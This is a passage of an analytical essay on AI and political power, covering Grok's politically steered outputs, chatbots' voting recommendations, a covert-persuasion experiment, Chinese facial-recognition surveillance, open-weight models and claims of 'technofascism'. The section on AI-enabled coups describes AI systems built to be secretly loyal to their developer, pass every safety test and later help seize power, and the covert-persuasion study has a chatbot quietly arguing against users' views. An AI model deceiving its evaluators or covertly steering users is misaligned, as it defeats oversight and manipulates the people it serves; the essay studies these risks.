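A model's owner can change its political output without any law requiring it, as xAI's changes to Grok show. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including some about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts. In July xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised, removed the instruction and put most of the blame on a separate code update.

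That same month, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and a day later Grok's answer was low birth rates. The New York Times, which reported this, put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, so the steering worked, but imprecisely.

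By October 2026, Grok and OpenAI's models gave sharply different answers about whom to vote for, at least when told to choose. *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026), describes a test in which Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American midterm races. The researchers asked about each race three times and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. When the models named a candidate from one of the two main parties, GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 answers (97%) and Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%). Both also refused hundreds of times.

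OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused the same question. Much of Grok's lean may also come from its web searches, which returned a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers. With search off and the candidates listed by name and party, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. That test changed two things at once, so it can't show how much the search mattered. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) adds that the researchers noticed extra hidden instructions in some Grok queries.

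### Does slant change anyone's mind?

A slanted model has a political tendency only if it changes what people think or do. *Hidden Persuaders* also had 935 American voters discuss the 2024 candidates with chatbots that had not been told to persuade anyone. After five exchanges, Biden's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But the researchers had arranged for everyone to talk about the election, which people rarely do with chatbots on their own. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, even though the midterms were weeks away.

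Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot, gave participants four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

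Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have shifted the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the covert effect on the full three-question scale is barely statistically significant.

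One reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks only a third of its users had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never encountered the subject. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved the people they reached by only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention, with a median of 54 words, is a much weaker argument than a whole conversation.

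Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably persuade more people but would also be easier to catch, because anybody can ask a chatbot the same question every week and compare the answers.

The experiment covered one issue on which few Americans have firm views, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised one. It also used only a system prompt. Further training can make a model more persuasive, and a company could pursue a slant for years. Small effects could also add up across many people. Suppose 300,000 people in an electorate of a million regularly use the same chatbot, and it moves 1% of them from one side to the other. Those 3,000 voters would be enough to reverse a result with a margin below 6,000.

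So the experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could secretly change a country's public opinion within weeks. It is less informative about people who ask a chatbot directly what to think, since their conversations are closer to the open one. It also does not cover the influence that Buyl and colleagues worry about, in which many journalists, students and officials write with the help of a few models and the balance of published text gradually shifts.

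### Could a model have no slant?

Whether a large language model carries political views depends on what "neutral" means. Suppose one of a country's two main parties wants to spend 2% of national income on defence and the other wants 6%. The average voter wants 3%, and most military analysts think the country needs 5%. A model's answer could count as neutral if it matched the midpoint between the parties (4%), the average voter's view (3%) or the analysts' view (5%), but an answer that met one of these standards would look slanted by the other two. If either party changed its target, the midpoint would shift even if nothing about the country's defences had changed.

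Declining to take a position doesn't make a model politically neutral. *Large Means Left* found that neutral answers to the German questionnaire matched particular parties rather than the political centre. Hall points out that a cautious answer can favour the status quo. Giving both sides requires deciding which views to include, and few people would want a chatbot to present the case for slavery as one reasonable view among several.

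Buyl and colleagues conclude that neutrality is a culturally defined idea and that laws enforcing it are open to political abuse. They would prefer that developers disclose their design choices and that regulators prevent one or two models from dominating. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) also argues that full neutrality is impossible but, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, treats neutrality as a matter of degree and holds that developers should still aim for it. This conclusion seems better, since Llama 4 scored 66% on Anthropic's test and Gemini 97%, and models seemed less slanted to the public when given a short instruction. Developers can reduce slant by a standard they have stated, even though no model could satisfy every standard.

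Hall suggests that companies could also offer models with different political leanings, so that no single model dictates values to everyone, but admits that people might then hear only what they already believe. This already happens to a small degree within a single product. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users put the same election questions to their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and off. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), turning memory on shifted answers about 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The answers differed mostly in emphasis, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

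## Does AI make authoritarian rule easier?

Authoritarian rulers stay in power partly through persuasion, and a chatbot that praises the government may help with that. They also have to know who opposes them, and they need officials and soldiers who will act against those people. AI could make surveillance cheaper, since software can go through video and messages that people once had to watch and read. It can also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs, and it can concentrate power in whoever owns the strongest systems if few organisations can afford to build them.

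Only cheaper watching has much direct evidence behind it, and most of that evidence comes from China.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Facial recognition software compares a face on camera with a database of known faces. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether it helps Chinese local governments prevent protest, and whether police orders help the firms that make it. They found 28,023 contracts in which the police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition firms, among nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The researchers then matched the contracts with 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that an automated database had collected from news reports between 2014 and 2020.

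When a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) had one standard deviation more unrest, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition software in the following quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used local weather as an instrumental variable, because a thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home but has little to do with a police budget. The estimate then rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. The same agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they hired fewer new police officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks.

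It was harder to measure whether the software reduced protest, because the police bought most of it where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much similar weather affected unrest in places with more and less of the software. If weather that favours protest led to eight extra incidents in a prefecture with an average amount of software, their estimates imply about six in a prefecture with one standard deviation more, and about four if the police there had also built up more cameras to go with it. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI that other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had bought from the same firms.

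This is probably the best evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government, but the estimate is imprecise. In two of the four versions of the analysis, the effect of the software is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Prefectures that bought a lot of software may also have stepped up other kinds of repression. The researchers found that police hiring didn't explain the result, but a database of contracts doesn't record things like warnings from neighbourhood officials. They claim that AI contributes to China's stability, not that it is the main reason for it.

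The firms gained too. In the two years after a firm won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five were for commercial customers. Such firms also became roughly three times as likely to start exporting, though very few exported. One likely reason is that police work gave them large amounts of data, which they could also use to improve products for shops and offices.

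Economists have often argued that dictatorships discourage invention because inventors fear that the ruler will take what they build. Here, spending on repression helped to pay for invention, and the resulting software made repression easier. Whatley found a similar cycle between gunpowder and slave-taking in West Africa.

### Who buys surveillance software abroad?

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), by the same economists, covers 1,636 foreign deals between 2008 and 2021, identified mostly through companies' own announcements. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of unrest. Chinese exports of other advanced technology showed no such pattern, and American exports of surveillance AI were not linked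 to the buyer's type of government.

The averages per importing country are less dramatic than the paper's title:

| | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Deals from all countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Deals from China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Deals from the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals to buy surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies did. But some economists claim that autocracies and weak democracies buy a lot of surveillance AI relative to how much other advanced technology they buy. China supplied about 26% of those countries' deals and 9% of the mature democracies' deals.

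In autocracies and weak democracies, buying Chinese systems during unrest was associated with a decline in the quality of political institutions. Mature democracies showed no such decline. This pattern would fit the invented example of the 100 states, in which the same medium had opposite effects depending on who controlled it. But a government that is already becoming more repressive would probably buy cameras anyway, so the figures don't show that the cameras caused the decline.

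### From faces to messages

Evidence about facial recognition shows that one kind of AI can help authoritarian rulers, but it shows little about whether chatbots do. Facial recognition does one job and, unlike a language model, can't read a letter or draft a police report. Language models could still help rulers monitor text, as facial recognition helps them monitor video.

In the United States, intelligence agencies already monitor social media, buy location data from commercial brokers and collect communications from telephone and internet companies. Until recently, they could collect far more than their staff could read. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warns that AI drastically increases what such agencies can do with their data.

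A rough calculation shows how much falling AI prices could reduce the cost of mass surveillance. Suppose a government wants to read every message in a city of a million people who each write 50 a day. If an analyst can read 2,000 messages a day, the job would take 25,000 analysts. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell much faster, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. At those prices, processing the city's 50 million daily messages would have cost $15 million a day at first and $20,000 a day by the end. Sorting a text message is easier than answering a science question, so the real cost would be lower still.

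Language models can also link anonymous writing to its author. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, cites research by Lermen and colleagues in which models did this on a large scale (*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, 2026).

AI can monitor messages cheaply, but not always accurately. If a system that read 50 million messages a day wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the police would get 50,000 false alarms a day. A democratic police force would find that useless, but a secret police force might not mind, because questioning innocent people also frightens everyone else. That fear can also make it harder for the ruler to learn what people think. The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts have argued that people under repression hide their opinions, which distorts what an AI system can learn from their writing.

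### Tank or musket?

Orwell called tanks tyrannical weapons and muskets democratic ones. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union recalled this contrast and thought large language models looked like tanks. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), Stanley is less sure and sees reasons to hope that they will end up more like muskets.

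In Stanley's worst case, one or a few companies control the models everyone depends on. Those companies could filter what people learn, read the private documents users upload, and refuse to serve people a government dislikes. In better cases, many organisations build models and people run them on their own computers. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on how making a model differs from running one.

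Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of money. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million to train and used 25,000 specialised chips. Stanley (2025), in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, compares this to building a railway, which is very expensive to lay and fairly cheap to run. Stanley thought that the gains from ever larger training runs had levelled off, which would have let smaller organisations catch up. That now looks wrong, since Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell.

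Running a model is much cheaper. According to *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (Stanley, 2025), ordinary laptops could run models as powerful as GPT-4 by late 2024. Developers shrink models partly by training a small one to match the outputs of a large one. For example, the large model might assign a 30% probability to "amazing" and 28% to "terrible" as the next word after "That movie was really", and the small one learns these percentages directly. Developers also store each parameter with fewer digits, which often reduces performance surprisingly little.

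Openly available models have stayed close behind the best commercial ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. This comparison excludes the stronger models that companies have not released.

| Task | What it takes | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Building one of the strongest models | Well over $100 million and tens of thousands of chips | Tank |
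| Adapting an open-weight model | Expertise, and anything from a few chips to tens of millions of dollars | In between |
| Running one copy | A laptop for a small model, a server for a large one | Musket |
| Running a million copies at once | Data centres | Tank |

Even where the musket comparison fits, it is only partly reassuring. Muskets did little for West African communities that could get them only from European slave traders, and people who run open-weight models similarly depend on a few companies to keep releasing them. In a law article, Atkinson (2025) argues that open-source generative AI doesn't break up oligopolies and can reinforce existing power structures. Stanley also concedes that most people don't want the trouble of running their own systems. Anyone can set up an email server, for example, but most people use Gmail or one of a few other large services.

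Orwell's rule has a deeper problem when applied to AI. Cheap rifles help rebels only because each rifle needs somebody to carry it, whereas an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, doesn't need a person to operate it. In the earlier example, the rebels had only a fifth of the government's 1,000,000 coins but could arm four times as many people with rifles. If both sides instead spend everything on AI agents at 10 coins each, the government gets 100,000 agents and the rebels get 20,000. Cutting the price to one coin gives both sides ten times as many agents and leaves the government with the same five-to-one advantage.

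So a falling price doesn't by itself make AI a democratic weapon. The example assumes that the side with more agents wins, which is plausible for reading messages or writing propaganda. But a dissident who needs to translate a manual or check a contract needs only one good copy, and that copy is just as useful if the government has a million.

### Fewer people to persuade

Soldiers who might disobey have often protected people from their government, and civilians can also stop a takeover by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared the politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Trade unions called a general strike, senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and he gave up after four days.

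Barak thinks AI could remove this protection. In East Germany, about one percent of the population informed for the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff. A government with AI agents would not need to recruit so many people, and the agents would not leak documents or refuse an illegal order unless somebody designed them to. Barak imagines a tax authority staffed by AI whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. A human clerk who reads the news may notice that the people under investigation are all critics of the president, but an AI agent that starts each file with no memory of the others may have no way of noticing, even if its developer trained it well.

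The example does not depend on robots or a great advance in AI, which makes it more convincing than most predictions of this kind. It also suggests a remedy. If the ruler allows it, a court or parliamentary committee could inspect the complete list of audits more easily than it could question thousands of clerks.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson (of the research institute Forethought), Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. An AI developer could build military systems that are secretly loyal to it, pass every safety test and later help it take power. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than any human at hacking, weapons design and strategy.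 In each case, the plotters would not need to win over large numbers of people, and failure to do so has stopped many coups.

The obvious remedy is to build AI systems that obey the law instead of a person. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), a long interview with Davidson, discusses the drawbacks of this approach. German history illustrates one drawback. In March 1933 parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. An AI civil service that obeyed every formally valid law would have obeyed those laws. Most human officials obeyed them too, but some resigned or warned the victims.

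In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend closer oversight of AI companies. A reader replying on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a cynical leader could use this as a reason to install allies at the companies. Leaders who took the risk seriously might also race harder so that their own side got there first. The first objection is a good reason not to give a president sole charge of the safeguards, but it isn't a reason to think a coup would be less likely without them.

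Another objection is that no group could keep such an advantage to itself. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, argues that rivals and eventually open models will match it. In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), Stanley also finds it hard to imagine that one organisation could keep a breakthrough secret for long. Engineers change jobs often, and many want to publish their work.

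Raschka's figure of three months supports this objection, but a coup can be over in days, and the advantage a lead gives matters more than its length. At the present pace of progress, a lead of a few months may not be enough to overpower an army. If AI systems began to do most AI research and greatly sped it up, three months might bring as much improvement as several years do now. The Mythos essay acknowledges that the spread of capabilities also creates a different danger, because a smaller group could then disrupt power grids or communications at a critical moment.

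The strongest reason to doubt that one person could seize a country soon is that AI systems still can't replace most of the people who use force. Police can use software to choose whom to arrest, but officers have to make the arrests, and no army could yet use machines instead of most of its soldiers. Developers also struggle to control their own models, as xAI's clumsy changes to Grok showed, so a plotter couldn't rely on the models to work as intended. AI probably reduces the number of people a ruler has to persuade, but a ruler still needs quite a lot of them.

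### When a supplier says no

Companies that sell access to their models can refuse some uses, a power that musket makers never had. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. It then did so, and Anthropic sued.

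OpenAI meanwhile signed its own deal. According to Barak, it forbids mass surveillance within the United States, including the analysis of commercially available data about Americans, and the use of the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI also agreed not to work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for now. Barak regretted that the contract doesn't rule out mass surveillance of foreigners, but thought the safeguards OpenAI builds into its systems would matter more than the contract's wording.

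Several readers disagreed. One quoted Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, who noted that a contractor usually can't end a contract just because the government has broken it. Another argued that mass surveillance can look exactly like ordinary data analysis, so neither the model nor OpenAI's engineers might recognise it, and doubted that OpenAI would have even a 50% chance of preventing surveillance if the Pentagon acted in bad faith. Barak replied that mass surveillance would require getting round the safeguards repeatedly without anyone noticing, and that a court case would help to expose it.

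The readers' argument is stronger, at least for classified work, where outsiders can't see what the model is doing. Safeguards against biological weapons can look for dangerous questions, but a request to sort a list of names and addresses is harmless in most offices, so it is harder to screen for misuse.

The dispute shows that a model's political effects depend partly on the contract under which it is supplied. The same model could be used to sort battlefield reports under one contract and Americans' location records under another. But a supplier's refusal may not stop a government. The Pentagon quickly found another supplier, although that one also asked for limits. Competition between AI companies therefore helped the government, whereas competition between printers had helped Luther. A government could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where no company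 could monitor its use. Openness makes language models more like muskets, but it also removes one of the few restraints on governments that use them.

### What rulers can't control

Rulers who want to use AI also have to worry about the answers chatbots give the public. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent withdrew two chatbots from its messaging service after one answered no when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. China now requires companies to test how their chatbots handle political questions, partly because censors can't read every answer in advance, as they could with a newspaper.

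Censorship inside a model is also hard to maintain once people can download it. Users soon found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The parameters of DeepSeek's R1 model were public, so the American search company Perplexity was able to retrain a copy to answer questions on these subjects. Stanley warns that such retraining may not undo all the censorship. A finished model that is trained to avoid a topic still contains the knowledge, but there is much less to recover if the developer removed the topic from the original training text.

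Perplexity's version did little to help most people in China, where companies can't legally offer such a chatbot to the public. As with the French king's control of newspapers, determined readers could get around the censorship, but most people read what the ruler allowed.

Opponents of authoritarian governments have also used AI. Stanley hopes that language models will let reporters and ordinary citizens search more government records than they could ever read themselves. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, the government arrested journalists, and a group of news outlets began using AI-generated presenters to read the news so that no reporter had to appear on screen. In Belarus, where riot police hid their faces while beating protesters in 2020, the computer artist Andrew Maximov demonstrated facial recognition software that could identify officers behind their masks. Both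 countries' rulers stayed in office after the disputed elections.

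## Is AI a fascist technology?

Some scholars go beyond the claim that AI can help authoritarian rulers and argue that there is something fascist about AI itself, or about the industry that makes it. Mark Coeckelbergh, the philosopher who helped to reassess Winner's essay, makes a version of this claim in *Technofascism* (2026), arguing that features of digital technologies, their governance and their political context "mirror features of fascism".

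Critics who call AI a fascist technology argue that it works in ways that resemble fascist rule, that its owners hold anti-democratic views, that the far right has eagerly adopted it, and that it can't exist without concentrated power. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and different authors rely on different ones.

### What the authors mean by fascism

In *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism*, the media theorist Christian Fuchs (2026) defines fascism as a combination of the leadership principle, nationalism, a division of the world into friends and enemies, and a militant patriarchy that idealises the soldier. Fascists also use terror against the enemies they have constructed. As a Marxist, Fuchs adds that fascism protects capitalism by blaming its crises on scapegoats. He distinguishes fascism from "digital authoritarianism", the use of technology for surveillance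 and censorship, which need not involve terror.

The German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff uses a much wider concept of fascism. In *AI and the New Fascism*, Mühlhoff (2025) warns of an alliance between the technology industry and the new right. The German original had spent 50 weeks on the *Spiegel* bestseller list by November 2026. According to Kremers (2026), in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, the book does not define fascism but gives three marks that are enough to diagnose it: hostility to democracy, readiness for violence, and the use of technology as an instrument of power. Mühlhoff knows that this covers far more than Mussolini and Hitler, and replies that people who define fascism narrowly may recognise its early forms too late.

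Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in computing at Goldsmiths in London, made an earlier version of the argument in *Resisting AI*, which appeared about six months before ChatGPT. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Is an Anti-Fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Possible?*, that fascism is a belief in totally transforming people and the planet through conflict, violence and destruction, rather than an ordinary position on the political spectrum.

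| Author | What counts as fascist | Main argument about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coeckelbergh | Features from the classic literature on fascism, authoritarianism and totalitarianism | Likeness of mechanism, organisation and ideology |
| Mühlhoff | Hostility to democracy, readiness for violence, technology as an instrument of power | The politics of owners, and automated exclusion |
| McQuillan | Total transformation through violence and destruction | Likeness to bureaucracy, and the industry's need for scale |
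| Fuchs | Leadership principle, nationalism, friend and enemy, militant patriarchy, terror | Owners' economic interests, and use by the far right |

Whether AI counts as fascist depends heavily on the definition. Stalin's Soviet Union was hostile to democracy, extremely violent and devoted to technology, so it would meet Mühlhoff's three marks, although few historians would call it fascist. Kremers objects that Mühlhoff's warning gets its urgency from memories of Hitler and Mussolini, while his concept of fascism covers much more than their regimes. This objection seems right, because the three marks show that something is dangerous, but not that it resembles Nazi Germany more than other dictatorships.

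### Does AI work like fascist rule?

McQuillan argues that because a neural network spreads what it has learned over a huge number of parameters, nobody can say exactly why it classified a particular person as a risk. An office that relies on the network can't give that person a proper reason, which makes the decision hard to appeal. Officials also become more distant from the people they deal with, as they do in any large bureaucracy. McQuillan expects some people to lose help they need and to die as a result.

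Mühlhoff raises a similar worry in his book. According to the summary in apabiz's *Extrem rechte Perspektiven auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), AI systems can admit or exclude people automatically, bypassing the rule of law, and these procedures and the industry's commercial interests reinforce each other.

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to select childcare-benefit claims for checking, and the model treated a foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Staff who reviewed a flagged claim did not learn why the model had flagged it. The authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 parents of fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The software was only part of the cause, because the law required full repayment for small mistakes and the courts upheld this for years.

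The harm McQuillan describes is real, but it happened in a democracy. Journalists and members of parliament exposed it, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. Like fascist governments, the Dutch model sorted people by origin without giving reasons, but colonial administrations and many immigration offices have done the same. A similarity to fascism is evidence that a technology is fascist only if the shared feature is more common under fascism than under other kinds of government.

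*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarianism in different types of regime. It finds the same features in democracies and autocracies, including overreliance on automation, the merging of large databases, and gaps in oversight. These features are not necessarily tied to accurate or advanced AI. The comparison supports McQuillan's warning that democracies are at risk too, but it counts against treating these features as signs of fascism.

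The political scientist Anton Shekhovtsov thinks the likeness to fascism is superficial. In *Worse than Fascism* (2026), he prefers the term "techno-oligarchy" and lists eight differences. Techno-oligarchs, for example, reject any duty to a collective, whereas fascists exalt the nation or race. They strip the state of its protective functions and keep its power to coerce, whereas fascists want a strong, total state. They also target whoever is currently in their way, rather than persecuting groups for what they are. Shekhovtsov still considers techno-oligarchy the greater danger.

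These contrasts are somewhat too tidy. Musk, for example, has promoted nationalist parties in Europe, which doesn't fit a picture of oligarchs who care nothing for collectives. But anyone can extend a list of resemblances or differences almost indefinitely, so neither list can settle whether AI makes fascism more likely.

### The politics of the owners

Much writing about technofascism focuses on the people who own AI companies. Deimann (2025), in *Techno-Faschismus*, defines it as a new authoritarianism driven largely by technology oligarchs such as Musk. The political theorist Benoit Dillet describes a merger between the big technology companies and the American state (*Technofascism and the AI Stage of Late Capitalism*, Blog of the APA, 2025). Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, notes that critics commonly point to owners' increasingly open racist, eugenic and militarist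 positions, and cites among other examples the investor Marc Andreessen's enthusiasm for the Futurist Marinetti.

Mühlhoff's core thesis, according to Mokre's review *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus*, is that AI companies and the Trump administration are entangled through both people and ideology. The clearest case is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led for a few months in 2025 and which set out to shrink the federal bureaucracy with AI. The government formally dissolved it in July 2026.

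Kremers thinks Mühlhoff conflates different ideologies. Cyberlibertarians want as small a state as possible. Neoreactionaries, who follow the blogger Curtis Yarvin, want to replace democracies with small states, each run by a chief executive with almost unlimited power. Both groups may dislike the present government, but they would replace it with very different ones.

Fuchs's argument relies more on what owners gain than on what they believe. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI thanked Trump for being "pro-business", and the heads of Apple and Google also praised him. Fuchs compares the industry with the German steelmakers who paid the Nazi party's debts in 1932, and concludes that digital capital may shift between supporting democracy and authoritarianism, depending on which is more profitable.

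Praise at a dinner is weak evidence, because companies flatter whoever regulates them. If Fuchs is right about the owners' motive, that also weakens the claim that AI is fascist, since owners who would back either system are opportunists rather than fascists. They are still dangerous, as the steelmakers were, but few people conclude from the steelmakers' donations that steel is a fascist material.

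If a foundation run by universities bought xAI, it could quickly rewrite Grok's standing instructions and stop selling to agencies it distrusted. But the models would be just as hard to explain, and using them to read a million people's messages would still cost little. The police could also buy from another company or download an open-weight model. The Dutch tax authority was publicly owned and answerable to parliament, and this didn't prevent the false accusations.

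Owners therefore have the most influence over a model's slant and who may use it. Their influence could be greater over a longer period. McQuillan points out that today's AI is a tiny part of what the same money could have developed, and that investors chose it. Different owners might have spent the last decade on smaller systems that can justify their decisions. Nobody can observe that alternative, so it is hard to say how different the politics of AI would have been.

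### What the far right makes of AI

apabiz, an anti-fascist archive in Berlin, read two years of seven German far-right magazines, along with a publisher's podcast. Its authors are open opponents of the far right, but they quote the magazines at length, and the picture is more mixed than talk of eager adoption suggests.

Some writers see AI mainly as an economic opportunity. *Junge Freiheit*, a national-conservative weekly, calls for more investment and less regulation so that Germany can keep up with the United States and China. *Krautzone*, a right-wing libertarian magazine, printed a debate about robots in which one editor expected more leisure and the other feared that mass unemployment would lead to extreme left-wing redistribution as long as everyone kept an equal vote.

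Others treat AI as a tool for propaganda. Alexander Kleine's company made AI-generated advertisements for the far-right party AfD in the 2025 federal election campaign. It also produces the memes for a popular social media account, which show muscular men and young blonde women. apabiz compares the look of the memes to Nazi propaganda.

Kleine says political images needn't be good art, because propaganda depends on speed, repetition and being everywhere. A writer in the neo-Nazi magazine *N.S. Heute* says the right has "no other choice" if it wants to reach young people.

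Many of the same magazines express fear of AI. *Compact*, which is full of conspiracy theories, warns of "enslavement by AI" and links the technology to a supposed elite plan to alter human beings. The Austrian writer Martin Lichtmesz finds AI-generated images almost demonic. A *Junge Freiheit* author predicts that digitalisation will end democracy and liberalism.

Complaints about "woke" chatbots are also common. One contributor to *Zuerst!* claims that image generators refuse to draw white people or Nazi architecture but will produce communist propaganda. Researchers have found that chatbots tend to lean left, so the general complaint has some basis, but the magazines exaggerate it. One neo-Nazi magazine printed an "interview" in which Grok supposedly listed the subjects nobody may criticise. When apabiz put the same questions to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the answers described general rules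 against incitement and discrimination instead.

Martin Sellner, an Austrian leader of the Identitarian movement, combines these attitudes. He wants the political right to campaign against AI, which he ties to his opposition to immigration, but also to use it, because he thinks the right would otherwise become politically irrelevant. He wants the right to build its own power instead of relying on American technology entrepreneurs. So the alliance that Mühlhoff describes in the United States is much looser in the German magazines.

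### What eager adoption shows

Even if the far right were wholly enthusiastic about AI, that would be weak evidence about whom AI helps, because authoritarians would want most useful technologies anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 new technologies favour authoritarian movements over their rivals, and that authoritarians eagerly adopt 90% of those and 80% of the rest. They would eagerly adopt 830 technologies, 270 of which favour them, so their enthusiasm for a technology would raise the probability that it favours them only from 30% to about 33%.

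| Evidence | Technologies that favour authoritarians (300) | Technologies that don't (700) | Probability of favouring them, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarians adopt it eagerly | 270 | 560 | 270 of 830, or about 0.33 |
| A study finds that they gain more than their rivals | 210 | 140 | 210 of 350, or 0.6 |

Eager adoption raises the probability that the technology favours authoritarians only from 0.3 to about 0.33. The second row assumes that a study would find a greater gain for authoritarians with probability 0.7 if the technology favoured them and 0.2 if it didn't. Such a finding doubles the probability, from 0.3 to 0.6. The size of the increase depends on how many times more likely the evidence is if the technology favours authoritarians than if it doesn't.

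Sellner's reasoning suggests that 0.8 is realistic. A movement that expects to become irrelevant without AI will adopt it even if AI helps its opponents more. The Nazis were also enthusiastic about radio, but their vote grew most when they had almost no airtime.

The Chinese evidence on facial recognition is more informative because it concerns a government's gain at the expense of protesters, but it covers only one sort of AI, used by a state. There is much less evidence on opposition movements. A comic-book project by Kleine's company had 30,000 Instagram followers by July 2026, but that figure doesn't measure votes or show what other parties gained from the same tools. A better test would show randomly chosen voters AI-made advertisements from several parties. If the AfD and its rivals each gained two points, AI would have made campaigning cheaper without favouring the far right.

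### Does AI require central power?

McQuillan comes closest to saying that AI depends on concentrated power. He calls scale the industry's central principle and points to the British government's AI plan of January 2025, which set up "growth zones" to give companies access to land and electricity. He regards such zones as places where normal planning rules and residents' right to object no longer apply. According to Kremers, Mühlhoff criticises the belief that a model's abilities sit inside a single machine, since modern AI depends on a worldwide network of data centres and human labour.

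AI would be inherently political in Winner's strong sense if it couldn't work without authoritarian power. The Swiss model Apertus is a good test of this condition. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They trained it on a publicly funded supercomputer and published its parameters, its training code and documentation of its data. Anyone may download the model, including the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters.

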